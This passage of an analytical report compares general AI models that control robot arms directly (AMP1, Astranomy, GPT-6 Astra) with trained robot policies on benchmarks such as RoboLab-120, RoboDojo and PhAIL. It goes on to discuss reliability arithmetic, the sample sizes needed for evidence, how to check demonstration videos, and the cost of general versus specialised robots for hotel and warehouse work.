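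### The real-robot trials

Bagherieh and colleagues tested AMP1 with Opus 5.5 on twelve tabletop tasks, using one arm, a two-finger gripper and three cameras. They compared it with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's VLA, and with FLUX 3 Action, a WAM. Each system attempted each task nine times across three copies of the robot, and the objects started in the same places for every system. The table gives the results for five tasks and the overall figures. Times are averages in seconds over successful trials only.

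| Task | π0.5 | FLUX 3 Action | AMP1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube to the left of a bowl | 5 of 9; 18 s | 9 of 9; 20 s | 9 of 9; 94 s |
| Put a cube and a banana in a bowl | 9 of 9; 26 s | 9 of 9; 30 s | 9 of 9; 182 s |
| Put every tool except the hammer in a bin | 3 of 9; 143 s | 2 of 9; 79 s | 9 of 9; 403 s |
| Put the upside-down bowl on a plate | 2 of 9; 92 s | 0 of 9 | 7 of 9; 484 s |
| Cover each cube with a cup, then uncover the yellow cube | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 9 of 9; 226 s |
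| All twelve tasks (108 trials each) | 27.8%; 62 s | 45.4%; 44 s | 96.3%; 280 s |

AMP1 averages 280 seconds, with 69 spent moving and 211 reasoning. The reasoning time includes running its programs and processing images.

The overall averages exaggerate the difference in speed, because the baselines mostly succeeded at the easier, quicker tasks. Weighted to match the mix of tasks that FLUX completed, AMP1's times average about 210 seconds, nearly five times FLUX's 44. The arm moves for only about 50 of those 210 seconds, so almost all of the difference comes from the arm stopping while the model works.

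Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on the task. All three systems put the cube and banana in the bowl every time, so a company that needed only that task would choose one of the faster policies. For the cups, succeeding slowly is better than failing. Cleaning a hotel room takes about sixty actions. If each took AMP1 as long as moving a single cube, the room would take 94 minutes, and the robot would spend 72 of them waiting.

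One rule of the trials favoured AMP1. When the arm hits something, its controller may stop it and report an error. AMP1 could clear the error and continue, but the trial ended if the system was one of the baselines, FLUX or π0.5. When Bagherieh and colleagues tested AMP1 without this ability, it succeeded in 94 of 108 trials (87.0%). Most of the loss came from one task, packing cans into a bin, where successes fell from nine to three. The paper's headline claim is that AMP1 cuts the failure rate 15-fold compared with FLUX and 20-fold compared with π0.5. With the same rule for all three systems, the reductions are still large, at about fourfold and sixfold.

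The comparison also leaves out fine-tuning, which companies normally do before using a robot foundation model. The baselines seem to have had none on the twelve tasks, although the Toyota study found that it was usually necessary for good results. A π0.5 fine-tuned on a few hundred demonstrations of packing cans might do that job reliably as well as quickly. The trials are therefore better evidence about instructions that nobody has prepared for than about repetitive work.

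The tasks also suited a system that pauses to reason, because the objects mostly stayed still while it did so and the five-minute limit per trial counted only the time the robot spent moving. Bagherieh and colleagues acknowledge that the model can't reconsider a path while the robot is executing it, so it may respond too late when something slips. They say AMPs are not yet practical, but argue that the alternatives aren't either, because a policy that fails every other task is useless however fast it is. This is a good argument if the robot must follow any instruction, but companies with narrower jobs can restrict the work until a fast policy succeeds often enough, as Amazon does.

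### Simulated tasks and the choice of model

Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) used simulation to run many more tests. Their paper, *RoboLab*, introduced RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks that test whether a robot can recognise objects, follow instructions about their number or position, and carry out procedures such as stacking. To avoid rewarding policies that had merely learned the simulator, they tested policies trained only on recordings of real robots. They found that scores on RoboLab-120 correlated with scores on real-world benchmarks.

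AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeded in 85.6% of episodes, compared with 49.2% for the best VLA on the public leaderboard and 42.9% for the best WAM, FLUX 3 Action. With vaguer instructions, AMP1's success rate fell only to 84.0%, while FLUX's fell to 28.4%. This could matter in a hotel, where a housekeeper may say "clear that up" without naming the objects. But the simulator paused while the model reasoned, so the scores don't measure speed.

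Of the 173 failures with Gemini, Bagherieh and colleagues attributed 121 to the benchmark. In 44 of these, they judged that the checking program had rejected a correct result. In the other 77, the object was too wide, heavy or awkward for an ordinary grasp. It is reasonable to discount the 44, but the case for discounting the 77 is less clear, because a hotel robot will also meet objects that don't fit its gripper. Another five episodes ended because Google's safety filter blocked a request, which would not happen to a company with its own small policy.

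The choice of model made a large difference:

| Model in the AMP1 harness | RoboLab-120 success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the best open-weight model tested | 64.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the weakest model tested | 12.8% |

More reasoning also raised Opus 5.5's score by 14.6 percentage points for about 90 cents more per episode, but it raised Gemini's by only 2.3 points for an extra $1.30. Gemini already succeeded at most tasks with little reasoning, so a buyer who wants more speed could start by turning its reasoning down.

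Strong models could also manage with poorer sensors. Without depth data, Opus 5.5 still succeeded in 81.1% of episodes, because it could work out distances by comparing the same point in several images. When the team also withheld the cameras' calibration, which relates points in an image to positions around the robot, the score fell to 75.8%. The model could move the wrist camera to known positions and calculate the calibration itself. Both workarounds took time, raising the average number of model calls per episode from 34.8 with full information to 46.3 without depth data and 53.5 without depth data or calibration. Haiku 5.5 couldn't compensate like this, and its score fell from 51.6% to 10.7%. A hotel using a cheaper model might therefore have to spend more on cameras.

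The team also gave the models ready-made routines for grasping and placing, much like the skills that SayCan selected from. The routines helped the six weakest models by up to 17.6 points but made the four strongest worse by up to 7.5. Bagherieh and colleagues think this is because the routines hid useful information. A grasping routine might retry several times and then report only that it had failed, whereas a strong model that commands each movement can detect what went wrong. Better routines with fuller reports might change this result.

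### Learning without changing the model

With the basic harness, AMP1 retains nothing from one episode to the next. Bagherieh and colleagues also built AMP1+, which keeps a folder of notes and Python code that the model reads before each task. The model learns by changing the contents of this folder, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same.

AMP1+ with Opus 5.5 and an empty folder succeeded 26.4% of the time on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks for two robot arms. The robot had camera images but no depth data or calibration, and the model received a description of each task and how the simulator would score it.

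In one experiment, the model practised each task separately, for up to 48 attempts. It attempted four new layouts at a time, and its only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded. It then reviewed the attempts and rewrote the folder. After practice, average success on new layouts reached 84.1%. In one task, the robot had to take a Mahjong tile and stand it at the end of a row. The model compared a success with a failure and found that the tile also had to be the right way up. It recorded which end was the top and, after another round, when to open the gripper. Success on new layouts of this task rose from 10% to 100%.

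In the other experiment, the model attempted each of the 42 tasks once, in random order, and kept a single folder of general lessons. Afterwards, it succeeded in 57.6% of new attempts across all the tasks. Some lessons helped with tasks it hadn't yet tried. After the first ten tasks, its success rate on the last twelve had risen from 24% to 47%. Later tasks did not erase what the model had learned from earlier ones.

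Most methods for teaching robots skills retrain a network, often once for each task. AMP1+ uses one unchanged model and one learning procedure, and it applies lessons from old tasks to new ones, which is the test of generality that Laird proposed. It also has the other parts of a cognitive architecture, because it organises perception, memory, decision and action the same way for every task. People can read its notes, correct them and copy them to another robot. The notes can also help another model, since Haiku 5.5 reached 19.8% with notes from its own practice but 42.7% with notes written by Opus 5.5.

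A hotel could use such a memory for standards that are hard to describe in advance, such as how far to fold back a duvet. The model could learn from a housekeeper's correction and apply it in every room.

The scores probably overstate what a buyer would get from the same amount of practice. For each task, the team ran the practice process five times, chose the folder that worked best on a second set of layouts, and reported its success on a third. Using a third set was sound, but a typical practice run would probably do worse than the best of five, and five runs could require 240 attempts at one task. On a real robot, someone would also have to reset the scene and judge the result each time, which in a hotel could mean unmaking a bed 240 times. The single pass through all the tasks is closer to ordinary work, but the team did it only once, in one order, and its score of 57.6% is too low for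 a hotel.

Neither experiment tested a long job with many interactions. The folder held general lessons about how to do tasks, and each attempt started in a new scene. A hotel robot also needs to remember facts about the current room, such as where the guest's phone is on the desk. The cup task in the real-robot trials came closest to testing this, because the robot had to remember which cup hid the yellow cube. AMP1 succeeded in all nine trials, but it had to remember only one fact for a few minutes.

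### Results from other groups

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) describes an earlier test in which GPT-6 Astra attempted RoboDojo without practice. Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, close to the 26.4% Opus 5.5 achieved before it had any memory. The table compares Astra with the two policies that ranked next in September 2026.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | GalaxeaVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
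| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% | 12.8% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% | 20.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% | 32.3% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% | 7.3% |
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% | 14.9% |

Astra was much better at open-ended tasks, but much worse at precise and long ones. Its result on long tasks counts against the claim that jobs with many steps need a general model, although poor arm control rather than poor planning may have been the cause. General models have improved quickly, and so have their competitors. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.9% in the same test. By 6 November, the leading entry on the RoboDojo leaderboard had reached 68.9%, well above both general models without practice but below AMP1+ after practice.

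NVIDIA's Astranomy is the closest rival to AMP1. Bagherieh and colleagues report that it scored 74.8% on RoboLab-120 with GPT-6 Astra. But with Opus 5.5 it scored only 25.3% on a subset of 30 tasks, where AMP1 scored 84.7% with the same model.

Bagherieh and colleagues identify three differences between the harnesses. Astranomy limits the model to one small movement at a time, while AMP1 lets it command a whole path. Astranomy doesn't let the model run code, so the model can't write a program to measure a bowl or calculate a grasp. AMP1 also provides a scene model that the AI can edit. Nobody has tested these differences separately. But Opus 5.5 lost less than one point when the team removed AMP1's perception tools, which build the scene model, so the small movements and the lack of code are more likely explanations.

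The comparison weakens one of Apple's conclusions. Bagherieh and colleagues say that the choice of model matters far more than any change to the harness, which was true of the changes they tested. But with Opus 5.5, AMP1 and Astranomy scored 59 points apart, a larger gap than the one between Opus 5.5 and Opus 4.5 in AMP1. A buyer should therefore test the model and the harness together, because a model's score in one harness may not predict its performance in another.

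The harness also affects cost. Bagherieh and colleagues estimate that an average RoboLab episode cost $1.39 with Opus 5.5 in AMP1. The reported cost for Astra in Astranomy, which calls the model for every small step, was $36.40. If each of the hotel room's ten activities cost $1.39, the model would add about $14 to the cost of every room.

Other work with Astra suggests that direct control isn't always best. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) compares Astra's direct commands with hybrid systems that combine it with trained policies or controllers. The hybrids performed better overall in several manipulation studies. In some successful cases, Astra prepared the scene and a trained policy made the next movement. These results seem to conflict with AMP1's results for ready-made routines, but a policy trained on good demonstrations may be better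 than the grasping routines Apple supplied.

The type of hand also matters. In *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra wrote code to control a hand with several fingers. The code failed to pick up a toy, even after Astra had reviewed its mistakes and received a hint from a person. Astra succeeded every time when it followed a grasping script written by a person. AMP1's results come from two-finger grippers, so they don't show that a general model can control every robot without ready-made skills. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) similarly notes that research as a whole has concentrated on particular benchmarks and settings, so it gives only a partial picture of what Astra can do.

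### Making direct control faster

Researchers disagree about whether general models will replace policies built for robots. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that one large model could handle both reasoning and movement. Zeyu Shen of Princeton was more sceptical, saying that Astra reacts too slowly to sudden changes. He added that it is too large to run on the robot, so the robot would probably need a small local model in case its internet connection failed.

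Bagherieh and colleagues expect model calls to keep getting cheaper, citing estimates that the price of a given level of capability has dropped about tenfold a year. At that rate, the hotel's $14 would fall to $1.40 in a year. Cheaper calls aren't necessarily faster, though smaller models often are. The team also proposes several changes that would reduce waiting directly.

The simplest way to save time is to reuse code. On RoboDojo, practice roughly halved the number of model calls in successful episodes, mainly because the model could run saved routines instead of writing them again. If reasoning time also halved in the real-robot trials, the average time would fall from 280 to about 175 seconds. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (2026) also found that reusable control programs and records of earlier successes could save time, and that experience from simulation could help a real robot.

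The model could also plan the next movement while the robot carries out the current one. This would save at most the 69 seconds the robot spends moving, so the average would still be at least 211 seconds. Also halving the reasoning time could bring the average down to about 106 seconds. However, the model would have to plan the next movement before the result of the current one was available.

The general model could also write a local control loop, a small program that reads the sensors many times a second and, for example, tightens the grip when an object begins to slip. The robot could then react without waiting for the model. But somebody has to make sure the program is safe, and the model has to predict which reactions the robot will need.

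Distillation could save the most time. As in FIERCE, a small policy would learn from the general model's successful episodes and then replace it for a task the robot repeats often. But the small policy could not invent a new method when a bowl was upside down, so the general model would have to remain available for such cases.

Direct control is far too slow for routine warehouse work. Vulcan stows an item about every 16 seconds, while AMP1 took 94 seconds to move a cube. A general model might still help with the occasional item that Vulcan can't extract, if waiting a few minutes costs less than sending the pod to a person. The hotel has more unusual situations and less need for speed in each one. It could use fine-tuned policies for sheets and towels, and call on the general model when they fail or something unexpected turns up. It would be acceptable for the robot to pause once in a room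 for three minutes, but not sixty times for shorter periods.

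## Measuring reliability and speed

Whichever combination of policies and models a buyer chooses, the robot has to get through the whole job, and small error rates multiply over many actions. If each action succeeds with probability p, whatever happened before it, a job of n actions finishes without an error with probability

P = pⁿ

Cleaning the hotel room takes about sixty actions. When each succeeds 99% of the time, the robot finishes 55% of rooms without an error. At 99.9%, it finishes 94%. In a hotel with forty rooms, the robot would make errors in about 18 rooms a day at the lower rate and about two at the higher rate. To finish 95% of rooms without an error, it could make only one error in about 1,170 actions.

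Errors matter less in the warehouse job. If each of its six activities succeeds 99% of the time, the robot moves 94% of items without an error, and a mistake usually affects one or two items instead of a whole room.

### Detection and recovery

The formula assumes that the robot never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that it detects a failed action with probability d and then tries once more, with the same chance of success as before. Each action now succeeds with probability

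q = p + (1 − p)dp

and the robot finishes the room with probability q⁶⁰.

| Success of each attempt | Rooms finished without recovery | If the robot detects half its failures | If it detects 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 20% | 65% |
| 99% | 55% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 94% | 97% | 99% |

A robot whose actions succeed 95% of the time and that detects 90% of its failures finishes more rooms than a robot whose actions succeed 99% of the time but that never checks its work. For the 99% robot, detecting 90% of failures helps about as much as making every action fail a tenth as often. With that detection, even unlimited retries would raise the share of rooms it finishes only from 93.7% to 94.1%, because most of the remaining failures are ones it didn't detect.

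These figures assume too high a success rate for second attempts. A gripper that slipped off a heavy pillow once will probably slip again, and a robot that has broken a glass can't retry. If only 30% of retries worked, the 99% robot with good detection would finish 64% of rooms, not 94%.

### When errors are not independent

Errors on a real robot tend to occur together. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes tests in which a robot arm moved several items between bins in each run. The times for items in the same run had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.71. Items in one run share a starting arrangement and camera view, so if one is difficult, the others probably are too.

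This can make the simple formula too pessimistic. If actions succeed 99.9% of the time in nine rooms out of ten and 90.9% in the tenth, perhaps because the guests left a mess, the average is still 99%, but the robot finishes 85% of rooms instead of 55%. Nearly all the errors occur in the difficult rooms, at five or six per room. If the hotel can recognise those rooms in advance, it can give them to a housekeeper.

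Dependence between actions can also lower a job's reliability. For example, a crooked sheet makes tucking it in more likely to fail. Separate tests of each action therefore aren't enough to calculate the job's reliability, and a buyer has to test the whole job. The formula is still useful for showing how demanding a long job is.

### Four measures and where they matter

Suppliers use several measures of performance, and a good result on one can hide a bad result on another:

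- The success rate is the share of attempts that reach the goal. It means little without a definition of the goal and a time limit.
- Throughput is the number of tasks completed successfully per hour, including time lost to failures.
- Interventions per hour counts the occasions on which a person has to help.
- Mean time between failures is the operating time divided by the number of failures.

Suppose a robot works for eight hours, tries to move 1,000 items, succeeds with 950 and needs help 16 times. Its success rate is 95%, its throughput is about 119 items an hour, and it needs two interventions an hour. It failed 50 times, so its mean time between failures is 9.6 minutes, but it dealt with most of those failures itself.

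In a warehouse, throughput and how often people must intervene matter most, since they determine how much work gets done and how many robots one person can look after. Moderate slowness is tolerable. Rivière and Denain found that robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but noted that a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot 2.5 times slower than a person would match the output of an eight-hour shift.

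Speed matters less in a home, where a robot that works while its owner is out could be five times slower and still be useful. Rivière and Denain think range and robustness matter more there than reliability on each task. That seems right when a failure is minor, such as a sock left on the floor, but not when it could cause damage, such as a tap left running. If the robot needs help while nobody is home, its work can stop until evening. The best single measure for a home may be the share of whole jobs the robot finishes without help.

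The hotel falls between the two. Its housekeepers can help, but each room has to be ready by check-in, so the manager needs to know the time per room and the number of calls per room.

### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose a supplier reports 300 attempts without a failure. If the robot's true failure rate were f, the chance of this result would be (1 − f)³⁰⁰. At f = 1%, that chance is about 5%, so the result supports the claim that the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, n attempts without a failure support an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate at the same confidence level.

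Small tests give little evidence of reliability. Ten attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. AMP1 succeeded nine times out of nine on several real tasks, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 28%. To show a failure rate below 1%, a supplier needs about 300 attempts if the robot never fails and about 470 if it fails once.

Amazon's stowing robot, at 224 items an hour, could make 300 attempts in 80 minutes. A robot that cleaned every room in a forty-room hotel once a day would need seven and a half days to clean 300 rooms. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take a little over 13 hours in the warehouse and 75 days in the hotel. Rare failures are therefore much harder to measure in the hotel, where a supplier who updates the model every month would change it before the test was finished.

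The rule also requires independent attempts under the conditions of the job, so 300 towels from one neat pile are weaker evidence than 300 from different bathrooms. In Arkhangelskiy's tests, each run averaged about 4.4 successful placements, but these provided only as much information as about two independent ones.

When a robot fails often, a small test leaves its true success rate uncertain. Seven successes in ten attempts could come from a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. Yet most of the 13 prominent papers on robot policies that Arkhangelskiy surveyed used 10 to 20 attempts per condition, and none reported confidence intervals or formally compared policies on matched attempts. The Toyota study was the exception he found.

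Ten runs can provide evidence of an improvement when the difference is large, although Positronic Robotics' *Nebius Build Berlin* (2026), a set of slides from the company where Arkhangelskiy works, claims that "10 runs don't prove anything". Laurente-Ticong reports an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra used real robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with a modified version. Luck alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the new software probably helped. The test still doesn't show that the improved robot is reliable, since a robot that fails a quarter of the time could succeed ten times in a row by luck.

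Detecting small differences takes far more data. Arkhangelskiy calculates that detecting a gap of five percentage points between two policies takes 600 to 1,500 matched attempts for each kind of object. He proposes comparing how long the policies take on every item, instead of only whether they succeed. With this method, 25 to 30 runs per object were usually enough to tell apart two of the three closest pairs of policies he tested. It needed fewer runs partly because it was looking for a larger difference, since the timing curves in those comparisons were 12 to 18 points apart at their widest. The method shows only that two policies differ, so someone still has to decide which is better for the job.

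### PhAIL's test of bin picking

The PhAIL benchmark tests robots on work very similar to the warehouse job. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported that Positronic Robotics launched it in March. The company also develops the open-source software that runs the tests. A Franka FR3 arm with a two-finger gripper moves items from one container to another. The setup has an over-the-shoulder camera and a wrist camera. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries, and the robot has 30 seconds for each.

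The developers fine-tuned or trained all four policies in the test on the same set of about 13 hours of demonstrations. A program chose at random which policy would run next, and the operator did not know which it was. The operator could stop the robot if it did something unsafe but couldn't otherwise intervene.

The first two columns of figures below give March results from Positronic Robotics' *Introducing PhAIL*. The last column comes from Arkhangelskiy's later analysis of about 1,000 runs, including 396 in which people teleoperated the arm.

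| Who or what moved the items | Items per hour | Share moved in time | Human-relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | Not used |
| Person, teleoperating the arm | 330 | 100% | 100% |
| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 13.8% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 13.3% |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 10.5% |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 6.4% |

A company deciding whether to automate should compare the robot with a person working by hand, and by that measure π0.5 had about 5% of human throughput. A researcher judging the policy should compare it with a person operating the same arm, where it reached 19%. The arm, gripper and controls made people four times slower, and π0.5 was five times slower than people using that equipment. A policy can learn through practice to work faster than its demonstrations, so the teleoperators' speed isn't an upper limit.

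Human-relative throughput also uses teleoperation as its baseline, but it penalises failures more heavily. Let F(t) be the share of items the robot moves within t seconds. The average time per item, counting any item that takes longer than 240 seconds or never arrives as 240, is

M = ∫₀²⁴⁰ (1 − F(t)) dt

The score for each object is the teleoperators' M divided by the policy's M, and the final score is the average over the four objects. A policy that moves 80% of items in 30 seconds each and loses the rest has an M of 72 seconds. Doubling its speed would reduce M to 60 seconds, but halving its losses would reduce it to 51. The 240-second limit therefore determines how heavily a failure counts, and a warehouse could choose another limit to match its own costs.

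Positronic also reports that π0.5 lasted 4.0 minutes between failures or assists. If each assist took a minute, one person could keep five such robots running, and together they would move about 256 items an hour. The same person could move five times as many by hand. But the four-minute figure is probably due largely to the time limit, which is also four minutes for a typical run of eight items. Running out of time was the most common reason a run fell short. The operator made a safety stop in only 4% to 5% of π0.5's runs, so its main problem was slowness rather than a constant need for help.

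The policies' ranking depends on the measure. π0.5 had the highest human-relative throughput, but GR00T, NVIDIA's foundation model, moved the most items within 30 seconds each. ACT was often quick and had the best chance of beating a teleoperator on a single item, but it also lost items more often. π0.5 and GR00T were statistically indistinguishable.

Positronic trained ACT only on this task, apart from a pretrained image-processing network, which makes it the most interesting entry for a buyer choosing between general and task-specific training. It ranked behind two adapted foundation models and ahead of a third, SmolVLA. Pretraining seems to have helped, but the advantage was modest. Arkhangelskiy used each model's default training recipe, so tuning one carefully might change the ranking.

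The setup mattered more than the difference between the best models. When operators put the shoulder camera on the side opposite the destination container, the other container partly blocked its view. GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8% to 35.6%, and π0.5's fell from 51.1% to 45.0%. A person doing the work would hardly notice this change. A warehouse should therefore test a policy at its own station, with the cameras where they will stay.

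More demonstrations may also help. The policies did best with wooden spoons, moving half of them in time after training on 340 minutes of demonstrations. They moved only 27% of the batteries after training on 134 minutes. Positronic found a strong correlation between training time and speed, but four objects are too few to separate the effect of more data from the effect of an object's size and how hard it is to grip, since batteries are small and harder to grip.

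PhAIL accepts new entries, so these rankings will soon be out of date. They show how four openly available policies performed with standard training. A company that worked on one station for a year could achieve much better results. Amazon's arms stow items at close to human speed.

### Holson's household challenges

In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 tasks for household robots in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, with a bronze, silver and gold medal in each of five categories. He explains that folding laundry happens to suit current methods, so videos of it can give the false impression that robots are ready for anything. His tasks needed skills that such videos don't show. The laundry events were folding an inside-out T-shirt, turning a sock inside out and hanging up a men's dress shirt. The hardest door event used a self-closing door that opens towards the robot, which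 has to hold it open with another limb or get through before it shuts.

He expected the tasks to take years, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. The company won gold in three categories and silver in the other two by fine-tuning its latest model, mostly on less than nine hours of data per task. It says the two gold tasks it missed were physically impossible for its robot, although a metal tool would have made one possible.

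This is strong evidence that a foundation model makes new skills cheaper to develop, but much weaker evidence that those skills are reliable. Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. At that success rate, a robot doing three such tasks in a row would finish all three 14% of the time, assuming the attempts were independent. The company says it did not try to maximize success rates, and its methods for improving a policy through practice would probably raise them.

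Robots' skills also may not transfer to new objects. Physical Intelligence's robot unlocked a lockbox and a door with a key, taking about five times as long as a person. Rivière and Denain noticed that it turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, which suggests that its training covered those particular locks. They found no evidence that it could open others. Transfer matters less in a hotel where every room has the same type of lock.

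### Success on longer tasks

Simulation makes it practical to test many longer tasks. RoboLab-120 gives each task a difficulty score equal to the number of subtasks plus up to three points for the hardest skill. Yang and colleagues call a task simple if it scores two or less and complex if it scores five or more. Complex tasks have more steps, harder skills or both, so the results don't isolate the effect of length.

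All 21 entries in NVIDIA's published results did worse on complex tasks than on simple ones. FLUX 3 Action's score fell from 49.1% on simple tasks to 39.2% on moderate ones and 28.2% on complex ones. π0.5 scored around 30% on both simple and moderate tasks, but only 13.5% on complex ones. AMP1's score fell much less, from 86.8% to 79.1%, perhaps because it checks its work and can try another method.

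Partial credit can conceal this decline. π0.5's average score, which counts completed steps, was higher on complex tasks (44.1) than on simple ones (38.9), even though it finished fewer than half as many complex tasks as simple ones. A longer task gives a policy more chances to earn points before it fails. The same problem affects the simulated humanoid test that Laurente-Ticong describes, where GPT-6.2 Astra led with 71 points out of 100 but completed only 61 of its 100 attempts. Partial scores can overstate a robot's usefulness to a hotel, which needs the whole room ready.

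The BEHAVIOR Challenge, organised by Stanford researchers, comes closer to testing whole household jobs. In 2025 it gave a simulated two-armed robot 50 long tasks that combined moving around a house with handling objects. The winning entry, adapted from π0.5, scored about 26% even with partial credit. Models have improved since then, so the result is better evidence of how hard such jobs are than of what current robots can do. The score may also overstate what the robot can do, because developers usually train policies for such benchmarks in the same simulator used for the test, a problem RoboLab-120 avoids.

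None of these tests shows whether long tasks need a general architecture, because a policy can fail one either by dropping an object or by losing track of the job. A useful test for a buyer is to run each activity separately, then the whole job. If the robot does much worse on the whole job than the separate results predict, the cause is probably how the activities affect each other or how the system keeps track of them.

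### How to read a demonstration

A video can prove that a robot did something once. A robot that succeeds one time in ten has a 90% chance of producing at least one good clip in 22 attempts. Companies can also make a robot look more capable through editing, outside help or carefully chosen conditions, and a buyer can check for each of these.

| What can mislead | How to check |
|---|---|
| Selected clips | Ask for the number of attempts and an uncut recording of all of them |
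| Sped-up video | Look for a visible clock, or time the same task live |
| Hidden teleoperation | Watch a live run with the remote controls disconnected, and ask for the control logs |
| Resets | Watch several attempts in a row and count how often a person touches the robot or objects |
| Familiar objects and places | Bring unfamiliar objects and choose the room on the day |

A video of a SkildAI robot putting earphones in their charging case gives a misleading impression of the robot's speed. Rivière and Denain estimated that it was at least three times slower than a person, but they couldn't be sure because the playback speed varied so much. They thought more highly of an uncut one-hour recording of a Figure humanoid handling parcels with a claimed 95% accuracy.

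Figure later held a ten-hour contest between its robots and an intern, Aimé Gérard. Soha's *Sinh viên đánh bại robot sau 10 tiếng thi phân loại* reports that he sorted 12,924 parcels and the robots 12,732. The result suggests that the robots were close to human speed, and it is hard to attribute to a lucky stretch because the contest was so long. But the reported averages, 2.79 seconds per parcel for Gérard and 2.83 for the robots, are calculated over the full ten hours. That includes Gérard's lunch and rest breaks, so he was faster while working. The robots swapped about once an hour to charge, so the contest doesn't show how long one robot could keep working.

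The totals also don't measure quality. Ayanna Howard, a roboticist and dean of engineering at Ohio State University, said the robots were not ready for real use because they sometimes placed parcels with the barcode facing the wrong way or dropped them off the conveyor. At the 95% accuracy Figure claimed in the earlier recording, the robots would have mishandled about 640 parcels.

Unfamiliar surroundings can expose problems that no one thought to test. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* describes a Fauna Robotics robot that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet. The company then bought a collection of carpets. Some older Agility Robotics robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position, a fault that a short test could easily miss.

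Buyers can't yet rely on a common standard for these tests. Krishnan Komaralingam, Rachakonda and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards an Understanding of Robotic Bin-Picking Throughput* that few standards exist even for bin picking. Their institute, the American standards agency NIST, is helping to develop one and has set up six different bin-picking systems for the purpose. For now, a buyer has to agree on the rules with the supplier before the test starts. The hotel could require that a room counts as finished only if an inspector finds nothing wrong, that every call to a housekeeper counts as an intervention, and that the supplier can't exclude a room after the robot has entered it.

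## Comparing the cost of one general system with several specialised ones

A robot can pass every test and still cost more than the people or machines it would replace. The most useful figure for comparing them is the cost of each completed task, such as one cleaned room or one item moved:

C = (P + YR + n(1 − r)F) / nr

P is what the buyer pays to purchase, install and adapt the robot. R is the yearly cost of maintenance, computing and supervision, and Y is the number of years the robot works. Over those years it makes n attempts and succeeds in a share r of them, and each failure costs F on average.

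Huxiu reports that Digit, a humanoid robot made by the American company Agility Robotics, costs about $200,000, plus $20,000 for deployment and $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or about $400,000 over five years. Agility disclosed some of these figures when it prepared to list its shares. Digit carries containers in warehouses and factories, but if a robot at the same price could clean a hotel room in an hour, it could clean four a day between checkout at eleven and check-in at three, or 7,300 in five years. If it succeeded in 90% of them and each failure cost $15, each successfully cleaned room would cost about $63.

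A housekeeper who takes half an hour to clean a room costs about $15 per room at the hourly labour cost Agility assumes, $30.50. Software and maintenance alone would cost the robot's owner about $27 per finished room, so the robot would be more expensive than the housekeeper even if the machine itself were free. If the robot could clean rooms for 20 hours a day, the cost per room would fall to about $14. Check-in times prevent it from cleaning rooms for that long, so the hotel would have to find it other work, such as folding laundry. The main economic argument for a general robot is that it could do this other work as well as clean rooms.

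### The break-even point

Suppose a company wants to automate several kinds of task. A general robot costs G, plus g to adapt it to each kind, while a specialised machine costs s for each. For n kinds of task, the two options cost the same when G + gn = sn, so the general robot is cheaper beyond

n = G / (s − g)

With illustrative figures of $200,000 for G, $20,000 for g and $60,000 for s, the break-even point is five kinds of task. If the general robot is so slow that the company needs three of them, the break-even point rises by an amount that depends on how the company spends g.

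| Situation | Break-even point |
|---|---|
| One general robot can do all the work | 5 |
| The company needs three, and copies the adaptation to each at no cost | 15 |
| It needs three, and $5,000 of each $20,000 is for equipment every robot needs | 20 |
| It needs three, and every robot needs the full $20,000 | Never |

Copying software costs almost nothing, but every robot that needs a new gripper adds a hardware cost. If adapting robots to new tasks mostly means changing their hardware, slow general robots may never be cheaper than specialised ones.

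The formula also assumes that the number of robots stays the same as the company adds tasks. Five specialised machines can work at the same time, but one general robot has to do their tasks in turn. Suppose each specialised machine would be busy for a share u of the time, and the general robot takes v times as long to do the same work. Each kind of task then takes up a share uv of a general robot, and with enough tasks to keep the robots busy, they are cheaper when

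uv < (s − g) / G

With the same figures, the right-hand side is 20%. A general robot that works as fast as the specialised machines is cheaper if those machines would be busy less than 20% of the time. If the general robot takes three times as long, the threshold falls to about 7%. The tasks must also be ones that can be done at different times of day. A hotel that needs beds made and bathrooms cleaned in the same four hours can't share one robot between the two jobs as easily as a workshop can.

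A specialised machine has a strong advantage when it is kept busy. An investor writing in The Business Times argues that a company that buys a humanoid to push a mop also pays for shoulders, hands and a balance system that don't make the floor any cleaner. This argument is convincing for a washroom in constant use, but less so where the specialised machine would stand idle most of the day.

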